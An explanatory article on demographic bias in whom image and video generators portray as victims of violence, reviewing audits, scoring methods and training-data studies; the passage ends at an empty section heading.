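# Who is shown as the victim when generative models depict violence

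## What a skew among generated victims is

Text-to-image and text-to-video generators turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture or a clip. When the prompt describes violence or danger, the output usually shows someone in harm's way. The prompt "a robber threatens someone in a car park at night" is unspecified, meaning that it calls for a person without stating sex, age, skin colour or origin. A realistic picture can't leave all of these open, so the generator has to give the threatened person a sex, an apparent age and a skin colour, as well as a build, clothes, an expression and a posture that looks more or less helpless. The robber needs the same details. If the generator shows a young white woman as the victim in 700 of 1,000 runs, it has a strong default for who gets robbed that the user didn't specify.

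The woman in a generated picture is not a real person, so any statement about her sex or skin colour refers to her perceived group. This is the category that a viewer or a classifier (a program that sorts images) assigns to her.

### From a caption to a picture

Developers train these models on images paired with captions. A common design is the diffusion model. During training, a program adds random noise to each image, and the model learns to predict from the noisy version and the caption how to change the image to recover the clean one. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this step to adapt two current open models in *EmergencyBias*, a study of generated accident scenes. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and the prompt, then removes the noise gradually, over 50 steps in the *EmergencyBias* set-up.

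The same prompt gives a different picture when the model starts from different noise, so each prompt has a spread of possible victims, and each run draws one of them. The model relies on associations it has learned between words and images, not on data about how often women are robbed. Where a training caption mentioned a robbery but left out the victim's sex, the photograph still showed it. Sampling settings also affect the spread. One of them, guidance, makes the model follow the prompt more strongly but reduces variety somewhat.

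Newer systems add a language model. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), GPT-4 turns the user's request into the prompt that the image model receives, filling in details where the request is vague. The people in early test images were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting to add more varied descriptions. Within eighteen months, OpenAI had merged the two parts. Its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built into the language model's architecture.

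Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, described how image systems work when a language model reads the prompt. The language model turns the user's prompt *u* and the developer's standing instructions *s* (the system prompt) into a numerical representation, *e* = *f*(*u*; *s*). The image generator then turns *e* and random noise *ε* into a picture, *x* = *g*(*e*, *ε*). Across eight models and 1,024 prompts built around occupations, the systems with a language model skewed more strongly than those without one. When the researchers decoded *e* back into words, the sex and other attributes in those words matched the generated image 64% of the time. The test did not involve violence, but a violent scene goes through the same steps. The system can give the victim a sex while it is still handling text, and if the expanded prompt reads "a frightened young woman", the image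 generator is unlikely to produce a man, whatever noise it starts from.

### Roles, skews and degrees of violence

The victim role is the position in a scene of the person who is hurt, threatened or in danger, as opposed to the attacker, a rescuer or a bystander. In the car park it belongs to the person facing the robber. The role can appear even where a prompt never assigned it. *Going PLACES* (2026), a project that tested image generators with participants in the Global South, showed its workshops the result of the prompt "A child drawing a gun and showing it to the mother". The generator had produced a mother pointing a gun at a child. The prompt named both people and made neither a victim. (One workshop picture proves only that this can happen, and says nothing about how often.)

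A skew is a stable gap, over many generations, between a group's share of a role and its share in a stated reference distribution, such as equal shares or the recorded victims of a crime. If women are the victims in 70 of 100 pictures and the reference is equal shares, the skew is 20 percentage points. The gap must be stable because a generator that shows women and men as victims equally often would still often produce 45 or 55 women in 100 pictures by chance. Tang and colleagues define bias the same way, as a difference that persists over repeated sampling, and use equal shares as their reference.

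How violent the picture is also matters, since providers forbid some violence and permit the rest. Explicit output is content that a provider's rules forbid, such as graphic injury or sexual violence. Bing's rules for its Image Creator prohibit content describing graphic violence or gore, which would cover the car park scene if the robber had cut the victim open. Borderline output implies or mildly shows harm, and the rules normally allow it. It might show the same victim frightened, or bruised and sitting on the kerb beside a police officer. A prompt from OpenAI's DALL·E 3 tests, "two men chasing a woman as she runs away", calls for a borderline scene, although OpenAI's concern was that an early version sometimes made the picture sexually suggestive.

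Providers draw the line between the two differently. Microsoft's *Harm categories*, the guide to a commercial content filter, rates violent images as safe, low, medium or high. Low covers scenes with little gore, and high covers detailed, very gory violence. Force used to intimidate an individual counts as medium, so an image of a bloodless armed robbery could pass or fail depending on the customer's threshold.

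Borderline output needs separate attention because requests for explicit violence often end there. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports a test with prompts written to elicit forbidden images. In the violence and gore category, 83.1% of prompts given to one of the product's two models produced an image within the rules, and the safeguards blocked another 16.3%. OpenAI's earlier *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives part of the explanation, which is that the model is trained to turn a violating request into a safe one in its "thinking" mode. Some of the permitted images presumably still show a victim, but neither card breaks down the results by who appears in the images.

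### Three shares that an audit can confuse

Studies of bias in harmless images mainly measure which people a generator produces, and for neutral portraits, counting faces is enough. A violent scene has at least two opposing roles, attacker and victim, and a count of faces combines them. A group's share therefore needs to be measured separately among all the people a model generates, among the people in violent scenes, and among the victims in those scenes.

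An invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose men make up half of all the people a generator produces. An auditor requests 100 pictures of one person attacking another outside a bar. Men are the attackers in 90 of them and the victims in 40. The auditor also requests 100 matched harmless pictures, with the same bar and the same two positions, in which one person talks to another.

| Where men appear | Count | Men's share |
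|---|---|---|
| All people the generator produces | | 50% |
| People in the violent scenes | 130 of 200 | 65% |
| Attackers | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Victims | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Person spoken to in the harmless scenes | 55 of 100 | 55% |

Men's share of the people shown rises from 50% to 65% when the scene turns violent, but they make up only 40% of the victims. The generator associates men with violence as attackers, and most often shows women as the ones hurt, even though women look under-represented in the violent pictures as a whole. An audit that only counted faces would detect the association between men and violence but miss this difference in roles.

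The last row of the table makes it possible to define a harm-specific skew: the change in a group's share when a matched violent scene replaces a harmless one. Write *v* for the group's share of victims, *h* for its share of the corresponding position in the harmless scene, and *r* for its share in the reference distribution. The ordinary skew is *v* − *r* and the harm-specific skew is *v* − *h*, and the two are related by

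*v* − *r* = (*v* − *h*) + (*h* − *r*).

Measured against equal shares, the men in the example have a skew of −10 points. This is the sum of a harm-specific skew of −15 and a default skew of +5 in harmless scenes, which partly hides the harm-specific skew.

Generated people can be heavily skewed by gender and race even when the prompt is harmless. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 images from four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced women 93.7% of the time, while GPT Image 1.5 produced men 70.6% of the time, and the classifier labelled over 96% of all the figures as white. If 90% of Gemini's victims were women, that would be 40 points above an equal share, but the skew might have nothing to do with violence. GPT Image 1.5 also produced men in 99.2% of images for "a human being" but in only 27.5% for "someone",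 so a violent prompt and the harmless prompt it is compared with have to use the same word for the person.

Researchers distinguished involvement in violence from role in it before image generators existed. In *Violence Profile No. 11*, Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980) coded the major characters in a decade of American network television drama, 3,222 of them male and 1,040 female. Female characters were less often involved in violence, whether as attackers, victims or both (45.9%, against 68.3% of male characters). Women made up about 24% of these characters but about 18% of those involved in violence. Their ratio of victims to attackers, however, was higher than men's, at 1.32 against 1.17.

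Work on generators has rarely measured all three shares. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (Schneider and Hagendorff, 2024) tested ten models from Stable Diffusion, an older open family, on prompts that named no age or race. A classifier labelled 12.36% of people as Black overall (the first share) and 25.45% in the violent scenes (the second). The classifier did not distinguish attackers from victims, so Black people's share of the victims could be well above or well below a quarter.

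Tang and colleagues come closer, since they labelled the person in crisis separately from the nearest bystander. The person in crisis was a man in 85.67% of cases and the bystander in 68.96%, a difference that a combined count would have hidden. However, their scenes show drownings, falls, fires, floods and car crashes, with no attackers. They also generated matched harmless scenes, but they compared the two kinds of scene using a score that averages both roles, so the comparison cannot show whether the person in crisis has a skew specific to harm.

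Even a correct victim share can hide a difference in what happens to the victims. In an early test, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) had text-only models continue the words "The victim". The victims in the continuations were slightly more often men, but the kind of violence differed by sex. Similarly, a victim share that pools images of street fights and domestic assaults could look balanced even if one category were strongly skewed towards men and the other towards women.

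### Where a skew can come from

The mix of victims that reaches viewers depends on model defaults, user requests and filters. Model defaults are the details a system supplies when the prompt omits them, including any that a language model adds. User requests can skew the mix even if the defaults are balanced. If 60% of the people asking for a victim specify a woman and the other 40% specify nothing, a generator that defaults to women half the time will produce women in 80% of the pictures.

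Filters remove or alter some of what remains, and they may not treat all groups alike. Balestri cites earlier work on commercial systems in which violent images of men got through more readily than comparable images of women. Filtering the training data can also change what a model generates by default. OpenAI relaxed some of its broad training-data filters for DALL·E 3 partly because they had biased the model against generating women, who were overrepresented in the sexual imagery the filters removed.

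It is hard to tell from the finished pictures alone whether a skew comes from the model's defaults or from a filter. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged 36 of 4,614 images. The experiment could not determine whether the model was more likely to produce unsafe images from prompts about women or the checker was more likely to flag images of women. The flags were for unsafe content in general, but an audit of violent scenes faces the same ambiguity.

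A skew in either direction can do harm. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) divides the harms that generated language does to the standing of social groups into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure, and the same categories apply to pictures. A group repeatedly shown as the victim acquires a reputation for weakness. Gerbner and colleagues interpreted television violence as a demonstration of power, showing who can hurt others and who cannot defend themselves. In their surveys, heavier viewing was associated, among some viewers, with the false belief that older people are the most likely victims of crime. That evidence is correlational and concerns broadcast drama, so it supports the worry about generated images only by analogy.

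When a group is rarely shown as victims, it is easy to mistake this for good treatment. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) uses "erasing" for systems that fail to recognise members of a group, and classes it as an extreme form of stereotyping. Tang and colleagues note that news and public communication often use pictures of emergencies, which can shape how audiences understand victims. If a charity illustrates a domestic violence campaign with generated images, and the injured never include an old man or a dark-skinned woman, the images will suggest to some of the people it wants to reach that the campaign isn't about them.

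## What audits have found when the prompt names no victim

The most direct audit would ask current generators for several hundred depictions of assault, without describing anyone involved, and count victims separately from attackers. No audit published by early December 2026 appears to have done this. Researchers have tested violent scenes without recording who the victim was, accidents where they did record the victim, sexual images without violence, and war scenes that often contain no victim. Readers can easily mistake the figures from these tests for findings about victims of violence.

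### Violent scenes without roles

In June 2024 Schneider and Hagendorff tested the five most downloaded Stable Diffusion models from each of two sites where developers share models, Hugging Face and Civit AI. All ten are now several generations old. Forty of the prompts described people without giving an age or race. Ten of these called for violence, two each for domestic violence, collective violence, war, sexual violence and hate crimes, and the other thirty called for nudity or sex. Each model ran each prompt 20 times with different starting noise, producing 200 violent images per model and 2,000 in all. DeepFace, a free face-analysis program, sorted the people into six racial categories.

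Black people appeared about three times as often in the violent images, where their share was 25.45%, as in the sexual ones, where it averaged 7.93%. The violent share is only about double their overall share of 12.36%, which is a poor baseline because it combines both sets, with three sexual images for every violent one. Weighting the two shares three to one gives 12.31%, almost exactly the overall figure. Nobody knows how often the same models would have shown Black people in a harmless street scene.

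The paper also puts Black people's share at 24.5% for gang violence. The weighting suggests that 25.45% covers all ten violence prompts, in which case their share was about the same in gang scenes as in the rest. A quarter is more than the sixth that equal shares across six categories would give, but it is not a majority, though the paper describes the gang images as predominantly of Black people. The 24.5% is also an average across models that differed widely. Stable Diffusion 3, the newest of the ten, produced 48% white people and 0.42% Black people for gang violence.

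The percentages can't be shares of images, because 0.42% is less than one image in 200. They could be shares of faces, if the scenes were crowded, or averages of the scores that DeepFace gives each face for each category. *Investigating toxicity and Bias in stable diffusion text-to-image models* (Schneider and Hagendorff, 2025), the journal version of the study, gives a standard deviation of 24.4 points around the 12.36%. Yes-or-no labels for each face would give about 33, so averaged scores seem more likely. If so, a figure of 25% could mean that a quarter of the faces were clearly Black, or that DeepFace gave uncertain scores to many faces in dark and bloody pictures.

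The labels don't separate attackers from victims, so the only clue to who was hurt is the prompt, and the prompts vary too much for a safe guess. A Black man in a gang scene could be either attacker or victim. In a picture of a hate crime he may well be the victim, since racist attacks are a familiar kind of hate crime. The study did not report the sex of the people in violent scenes, and its standing instructions limited the models to showing adults, so its results can't be used to estimate how often the victim would be a woman or a child.

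Other audits suggest that many of the people in such images are attackers. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) reports that Flux-1, an open image model, showed men performing the action in 68% of images of negative actions and 51% of images of positive ones. Flux-1 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 also showed over 90% of the people in terrorism-related images as Middle Eastern. *Language Agents for Detecting Implicit Stereotypes in Text-to-image Models at Scale* (2023) reports that violence prompts often produced African, Latino or Muslim figures, but does not say whether they were attackers or victims. These findings support an association between certain groups and violence, but leave open whether the generators also show those groups being hurt.

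### Accidents, where the victim has a label

Tang and colleagues labelled the person in danger separately and tested seven current models. Five were commercial (FLUX.2-pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, GPT Image 1.5, Qwen-Image-2 and Seedream 5) and two were open (FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image-2512). The scenes were a drowning at a riverside, a fall on a subway platform, a fall on a city street, an apartment fire, a car accident and a flood. Each model generated ten images for each of 60 prompts, giving 4,200 emergency images, and the researchers added 1,050 matched harmless ones. Many prompts specified the bystander's sex, age or origin, so the shares below come only from the "blank" prompts, which specified none of these for anyone.

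| Perceived group | Person in crisis | Nearest bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 85.67% | 68.96% |
| Women | 14.33% | 31.04% |
| Young | 35.11% | 37.31% |
| Middle-aged | 57.03% | 59.25% |
| Older | 7.86% | 3.43% |
| Light skin | 27.04% | 43.35% |
| Medium skin | 68.16% | 50.32% |
| Dark skin | 4.81% | 6.33% |

In images of accidents, the person in crisis was a man six times out of seven. Older people were rare in both roles, but more than twice as common among those in danger as among bystanders. Dark-skinned people made up less than 5% of those in crisis.

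To summarise such shares, Tang and colleagues use a demographic bias score. For an attribute with *n* groups whose shares are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is the average distance from an equal share:

score = (1/*n*) × Σ |*p*ᵢ − 1/*n*|.

With two groups, both shares are equally far from 50%, so the score is the distance between men's share and 50%. For the person in crisis that is 85.67 − 50 = 35.67 points, and for the bystander it is 68.96 − 50 = 18.96 points. The gender score is the average of the two roles, 27.32. The same steps give 18.46 for age and 20.61 for skin tone, and the mean of the three attributes is 22.13.

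The overall score was 13.82 in the harmless scenes and 8.31 points higher in the emergencies. The gender score rose most, from 15.48 to 27.32, followed by age (10.69 to 18.46) and skin tone (15.29 to 20.61). Tang and colleagues conclude that emergencies intensify existing skews. The scores are consistent with that conclusion, but also with others, because the formula ignores the direction of each skew. A generator that showed 90% women in harmless scenes and 90% men in accidents would get the same gender score for both, even though the share of men rose from 10% to 90%.

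The published scores allow only a loose bound on the change for the person in crisis. If the harmless gender score also averages two positions, their distances from 50% add up to 30.96 points, so men can have filled at most 80.96% of either position. Men's share of the position that becomes the person in crisis would then have risen by at least 4.7 points. A rise of 4.7 points is too small to rely on with a few hundred images, but the real change could be much larger.

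### Why pooling models can lower the score

The overall score of 22.13 measures the skew across the pooled images of all seven models. The models' separate scores average 26.93. If every model contributes equally, the pooled score can't exceed that average, because pooling cancels opposite skews.

In Balestri's harmless portraits, 93.7% of Gemini's images showed women and 70.6% of GPT Image 1.5's showed men. These shares are 43.7 and 20.6 points from an equal split, or about 32 on average. In a pool with the same number of images from each model, women would make up about 62%, only about 12 points from an equal split. The pooled figure would understate the strong default that a person using either product would see.

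In the emergency scenes, the gap between the models' combined score and the average of their individual scores is widest for age (18.46 against 26.85). This suggests that the models differ in whether they show the people in an emergency as young or middle-aged. Chance also widens the gap, because random deviations in either direction count as skew when each model is measured alone but partly cancel out when the results are pooled.

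Pooling the models could also explain some of the increase in skew from harmless scenes to emergencies. If some models default to women in harmless scenes and others to men, the combined score for those scenes will be low. If all of them then show men drowning, the score will rise sharply, even if no single model has become more skewed. Comparing each model's shares of women and men in harmless scenes and in emergencies would settle this, but the published comparison combines the models.

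Scores varied considerably by model. Gemini 3.1 had the lowest overall score, 17.55, and the other four commercial models scored between 23.68 and 24.63. The two open models scored 36.66 and 37.12. The differences were largest for gender, where Gemini scored 9.32 and Qwen-Image-2512 scored 44.74. Qwen's score means that one sex, almost certainly men, filled about 95% of the two roles on average.

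FLUX.2-pro, Gemini 3.1 and GPT Image 1.5 all have a skin-tone score of exactly 22.22. A model gets this score if it never shows one of the three skin-tone groups and gives each of the other two at least a third of the images. Other mixtures can produce it too, but the identical scores suggest that these three models showed no dark-skinned people in the blank emergency scenes, either in danger or standing by.

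### Prompt wording and labels

A man in crisis is a notable result because the prompts did not hint at one. The template asks for a scene "showing the visible reaction and behavior of" a nearby person when something happens. The supplement includes three of the blank prompts, in which "someone" struggles in the water, "a person" collapses on a platform and "a pedestrian" is injured in traffic. None of these words implies a sex.

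Generators can still produce very different results from different neutral words, as GPT Image 1.5, one of the seven models, did with "a human being" and "someone" in Balestri's test. Tang and colleagues use several nouns for the victim but always call the bystander a "person", so part of the 17-point difference between the two roles may come from the nouns. Their template also makes the bystander's reaction the subject of the picture and mentions the victim only at the end. A prompt focused on the drowning person might produce a different mix.

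Three language models labelled the images by majority vote, and the researchers compared the results with labels from four people on 400 images. The average agreement of 88.20% covers what the bystander was doing, such as posture and physical help. The researchers report no agreement figure for the sex, age or skin tone of the person in crisis, although the main findings about victims depend on those labels. They also describe images in which faces were too unclear to classify or the bystander seemed to be in danger too. When someone is struggling in a river, little more than a head and an arm may be visible. If the labelling models tended to call such figures men, the reported share of men among victims would be too high. Smoke, water and poor light could similarly shift skin-tone labels from light towards medium, and medium skin was 18 points more common among people in crisis than among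 bystanders.

When the prompt specified the bystander, male bystanders helped in 61.50% of cases and female ones in 55.64%. Dark-skinned bystanders helped more often than any other group, in 66.85% of cases, though they were rare when the prompt left the choice to the model. Tang and colleagues then trained a correction called ActionAlign, a short learned code added to the prompt. It cut the gap in helping between men and women by 78.14% on FLUX.1-dev but only 15.90% on Qwen-Image-2512. Neither these prompts nor the correction varied the victim, so the results don't show whether a woman in danger is more likely to get help than a man.

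The study also compares every share with an equal split. If most recorded victims of these accidents are men, part of the skew towards men would match the record. The bigger limit for the question of violence is that these scenes have no attacker. A model that associates men with falling onto train tracks may still associate women with being followed home.

### Sexual images without gender words

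Women are the more common default in some sexual images, but the results vary sharply by model. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models that each handle both text and images. They wrote ten prompts for sexually explicit pictures using neutral terms such as "a person", and generated ten images per prompt with each model. They switched off the external safety filters, so the results reflect the models' own defaults.

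Bagel showed women 80% of the time, VILA-U 62.7%, Janus 55.6% and Janus Pro 18%. The fifth model, TokenFlow, could not produce explicit images. Two people independently labelled the sex of each figure and agreed in 95.6% of cases, which makes these labels more dependable than those of an unchecked classifier, but the labellers had only two categories.

Each model made only 100 images, all from the same ten prompts, so Janus's 55.6% is compatible with an even split. Bagel and Janus Pro are too far apart for chance to be a likely explanation. Women's share fell from slightly over half in Janus to less than a fifth in Janus Pro, a larger version from the same developer, DeepSeek, with more training data. Leng and colleagues present the results as a tendency to depict women disproportionately, but only three of the four models show this tendency, and it is weak in one of them.

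These images don't necessarily show a victim, because the prompts were for sexual content, with no mention of force or fear, and nudity alone doesn't show that someone is being harmed in the scene. If a generator showed 80% women for a neutral sexual prompt, it might show an even higher percentage of women as victims of sexual assault, or it might show the same percentage. The researchers would need to compare matched prompts, one with coercion and one without, to find out.

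### Why the results do not describe one typical victim

The table shows why these studies can't be combined into a single profile of the victim, with race taken from one, age from another and sex from a third.

| Study | Kind of scene | Whom the researchers labelled | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and Hagendorff | Violence of five kinds | Everyone, in any role | Black people 25.45% |
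| Tang and colleagues | Accidents, fires and floods | The person in crisis | Men 85.67%, dark skin 4.81% |
| Leng and colleagues | Sexual, without violence | The people shown | Women 18% to 80%, depending on the model |

The 25.45% and the 4.81% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. DeepFace assigned racial categories, while the language models rated skin on a ten-point scale and counted the top four points as dark. The images also came from different generations of models. One figure includes attackers, but the scenes behind the other have none. A generator could show many Black men committing violence and almost no dark-skinned people being rescued from a flood.

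Even within one study, the share of people with each trait doesn't show how many have all of them. In the accident scenes, 85.67% of people in crisis were men, 57.03% were middle-aged and 68.16% had medium skin. The "typical" victim these figures suggest, a middle-aged man with medium skin, could account for anywhere from 10.86% to 57.03% of the people in crisis. If most of the middle-aged people had light or dark skin, for example, the share would be below three in ten. Readers can't work out the exact share unless the researchers publish how often the traits occur together.

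### War scenes with the victim missing

Recent studies of how generators portray war also describe who appears in the images. *Memory of the multitude and representation in AI-generated images of war* (Laba, Roman and Parmelee, 2025) describes 200 images that Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion produced in August 2024 from 23 prompts about the war between Russia and Ukraine. People appeared in 156 of the images, and soldiers in 103 of those. The soldiers were mostly adult men, good-looking and calm. Images of death and injury were often missing, as were children and refugees.

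Men dominate these scenes, but that is little evidence of who the victims are. A soldier looking out over a ruined street might be an attacker, a defender or someone who has just lost a home. Civilians appeared more often when the prompt took a Ukrainian point of view, usually in distant shots. The two coders also agreed only moderately on the labels for sex.

Generated images of violence sometimes show almost no victims. Makhortykh and Bareikytė (2025), in *Generic visuality of war?*, asked Midjourney and the Russian generator Kandinsky for professional photographs of 41 Ukrainian cities under attack, occupied or liberated. The images, from March 2024, mostly showed ruined buildings, often from above as if from a drone. Both models rarely showed people and almost never showed the dead or wounded graphically. Kandinsky refused every prompt about a Russian attack. The prompts named a city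 but no person, which may partly explain why so few people appeared.

Each group's share depends on whether images without a victim are counted. If 1,000 requests for an attack produce 900 empty streets and 100 images with one victim each, and 80 of those victims are women, then women make up 80% of the victims shown but appear as victims in only 8% of the images. A generator that shows fewer victims could have a larger skew among those it does show. An audit therefore has to report how often a victim appears as well as who the victims are.

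In *Visualizing conflict*, Theodosiou, Papa and Markou (2026) gave DALL-E and DeepAI 28 captions from news photographs of the war between Israel and Hamas. Every person in the 20 images they analysed was a civilian, in contrast to the soldiers in the images of Ukraine. Mothers and children were prominent, along with lone figures walking through rubble, and clothing usually marked the people as Palestinian. Because no fighters appeared, the images did not show the cause of the destruction.

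This could mean that the tools show women and children as the victims of war by default, but the study's design can't establish that. News captions often identify the people in the photograph, so some prompts may have specified the victim. The researchers also chose the ten images per tool that journalism students had rated highest for realism, aesthetics and impact, and a mother with a child among ruins is likely to score well on impact. The contrast with the Ukraine images shows at least that "war" is too broad a category to have a single default victim.

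### Attacks and video

For attacks between individuals, the closest evidence to a direct count of victims still comes from text models. In OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, continuations of the prompt "The victim" tended to describe men being shot, beaten or stabbed, and women suffering sexual misconduct or domestic abuse. The paper notes that this could reflect crime patterns in the United States. The models are long obsolete, and a sentence can leave out a victim's sex, which a picture usually shows. If image generators follow the same division, the sex of the victims in an audit that asked only for "an assault" would depend on which kind of assault the model depicted.

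Video would make it easier to tell the attacker from the victim. In a still picture of two people struggling, it can be impossible to see who started it, while a clip may show one person approach and strike the other. But the available audits of video generators do not report who gets hurt. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025) examined Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and found that it often associated particular professions and behaviours with one sex. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) covered 17 occupations and 7 awards, and found race and gender associations that mirrored the real demographics of each.

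The second of these audits tested prompts that explicitly asked for less biased videos, a remedy someone might try on violent scenes. These prompts reduced the measured associations, but using them indiscriminately sometimes shifted harmful associations towards groups that were already marginalised. In a clip of a robbery, asking for more varied people could change the robber, the victim or both. If it made the robbers Black more often and left the victims unchanged, it would strengthen the stereotype even though the cast looked more diverse.

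## What violent images in the training data show

The simplest explanation for a skew among generated victims is that the model reproduces a skew in its training images. If most training images captioned "assault" show an injured woman, a prompt about an assault will tend to produce one. This requires that images on the web show some groups as victims more often than others, that captions link those images to words users type, and that the model learns the link. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but rarely for depictions of victims.

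Another explanation is that a model trained on pictures of faces, kitchens, torn clothes and red liquid may be able to combine them into an injured person without training on any pictures of injured people. That victim would look like the people in ordinary pictures, whatever the violent images in the training data show.

### Whom the news shows as victims

Web datasets collect images from news sites, shops, picture agencies, fan pages and many other sources. Research on who appears as a victim has focused on news, largely on American television, so it is only indirect evidence of what a dataset contains.

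The University of Illinois' *Muslims and Latinos much more prominent in TV crime news* describes a study of national news by Travis Dixon and Charlotte Williams. They sampled 146 episodes from eight networks and cable channels between 2008 and 2012, and 90 of those episodes contained crime stories. Black people made up 22% of the homicide victims shown, compared with 48% in national crime reports. The Daily Illini's *Television news misrepresents Latinos and Muslims, University professor finds* (2015) reports that the news over-represented white victims by 11 points and victims of other races by 14.

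Local news in Los Angeles gave a different result over the same years. *Racial bias and news media reporting*, from The Journalist's Resource, summarises another study by Dixon, in which white people were 35% of the homicide victims on screen but 13% of those in crime reports. Latino victims were underrepresented, while Black victims appeared about as often as in those reports. An older study of Los Angeles and Orange Counties, *Race and the misrepresentation of victimization on local television news* (2000), found the same pattern for all three groups.

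*Examining disparities in harmful reporting on community firearm violence* (Beard, Eschliman and colleagues, 2026) matched 303 local television clips from Philadelphia in 2021 to police records of the 394 people shot. About 84% of these victims were Black and about 84% were male. Coverage of Black victims, adults and people who survived was more likely to include graphic or explicit content. If web images follow the same pattern, the bloodiest pictures of shootings show a different mix of people from the milder ones, and filtering out gore would change the mix that remains.

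These results conflict less than they seem to, because most of them compare the news with crime records. A model learns only from the pictures, so the relevant measure is each group's raw share of the victims shown. White victims were heavily over-represented on Los Angeles television but made up only about a third of the total. If a model were trained on those broadcasts, most of the victims in its training data would not be white.

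The amount of coverage per victim also affects the raw share. In *Quantifying racial disparities in media representations of gun violence at scale*, Bagley, Burtner and colleagues (2026) linked 35,991 American articles to specific shootings. A mass shooting in a mostly white neighbourhood received about ten articles, while a similar one in a neighbourhood where most residents were people of colour received about four. About 70% of all shootings with injuries or deaths in 2022 happened in neighbourhoods where most residents were people of colour. If mass shootings were split the same way, 100 of them would produce about 300 articles on white neighbourhoods and 280 on the others, so the extra coverage would roughly cancel the difference in the number of shootings. Shootings that involved police, by contrast, received more coverage where most residents were people of colour.

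Bagley and colleagues measured text and neighbourhoods, not photographs, and a neighbourhood's racial or ethnic majority doesn't establish the victim's race or ethnicity. The same limit applies to Stanford University's *news coverage in Chicago disproportionately devalues Black and Hispanic lives*, which found that homicide victims killed in mainly Black and Hispanic areas received less coverage than those killed in mostly white ones.

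The sex of the victims depends on the crime. *Exploring UK Knife crime and its associated factors* counted 911 victims in 692 British online news reports from 2011 to 2021, of whom 72.8% were male and 22.2% female. Most reports did not mention the victim's race, so their captions probably did not either. Coverage of missing people shifts towards women and girls. *Racial and gender differences in missing children's recovery chances* reviews research in which women were under-represented in the media overall but sometimes received more coverage than men when they were victims. Most of that coverage went to white women. In 2010, Gilchrist found about 3.5 times as much news coverage of white women as of Aboriginal women.

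Training images also include stills from film and television fiction. In the television drama that Gerbner and colleagues coded, women had a higher ratio of victims to attackers than men did. The typical victim therefore varies by source, and a model could learn from an image dataset that men get stabbed, that white women go missing and that women on screen are easier targets than men.

News research has another limitation as a way to predict what a model learns. Researchers count the people a story presents as victims, but the picture next to the story often shows the person alive and well, in a school portrait or a holiday snapshot. Such a picture could teach a model to associate "murder victim" with a smiling teenager, but it would teach very little about what an injured person looks like.

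### What audits of image datasets have counted

The best-known open datasets come from LAION, a project that extracted image links and captions from Common Crawl, an archive of the web. The captions are mostly alt text, the description that a website attaches to an image. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION data. Developers of commercial models seldom disclose their training data, so the open datasets are the only ones this large that outsiders can inspect.

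In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) audited 3.2 million captions sampled from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the larger LAION-2B-en. They used a program trained to detect misogyny and racism, which scored each caption for hateful, targeted and aggressive language. At least one score passed the threshold in 0.298% of the sampled captions from the smaller dataset and 0.344% of those from the larger one. Aggressive language was the least common of the three types.

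These rates count only hostile wording, so a news photograph of a murder scene with a neutral caption would not be included. The researchers also found captions about sexual violence against women attached to inoffensive pictures that LAION's own filter had rated safe. A model trained on such a pair would learn to connect the violent words with an ordinary-looking woman, even if a developer had removed every violent image.

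Other audits looked for illegal or explicit pictures. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that one researcher identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, which led to the dataset's withdrawal in December 2023. Those images show real victims, but the search was meant to find the files, and the count does not include information about the children's sex or skin colour.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest thing to a count by group. It used classifiers to label the perceived sex and race or ethnicity of almost 200 million people in 107.5 million images. About 42% were men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed. White people were about 28% of the total, four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. More than half of all the people had no clear racial label. The racial labels agreed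 only moderately well with those of human annotators, about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

The researchers then retrieved images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole dataset.

| Perceived group | Change in share in crime-related captions |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
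| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The changes are relative, so +51% means Black people's share was about one and a half times its usual size. White people's usual share is much larger. With four white people for every Black person in the dataset as a whole, these changes would still leave about two white people for every Black person in the crime images.

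The method is much better suited to finding attackers than victims. The word list includes "murderer", "mugger", "suspect" and "perpetrator", along with acts such as "assault" and "homicide", but no word for the person who is hurt. The researchers also discarded images that showed people of different sexes when they counted by sex, and images with mixed racial labels when they counted by race. The count by sex would therefore exclude a photograph of a man threatening a woman, although that kind of image could teach a model who attacks whom.

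A second analysis bears more directly on who is shown as a victim. A language model that can read images described each person in the dataset, and Girrbach and colleagues looked for topics that were unusually common for each combination of sex and race. "Assault" and "injury" were both among the top 20 for Black men. Most of that list is about sport, including basketball, rugby and three kinds of football, so at least some of the injuries may have come from sport rather than violence. Middle Eastern men were associated with firearms, military service and military occupation, which could mean soldiers, insurgents or people living under an army. No topic about violence or injury reached the top 20 for any group of women.

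No published audit appears to have counted the victims of violence in an image-text dataset by sex, age or skin colour. The most important evidence for the claim that models repeat the victims in their data is therefore missing, namely how often the data shows each group as the victim.

### Whether a model copies what the dataset shows

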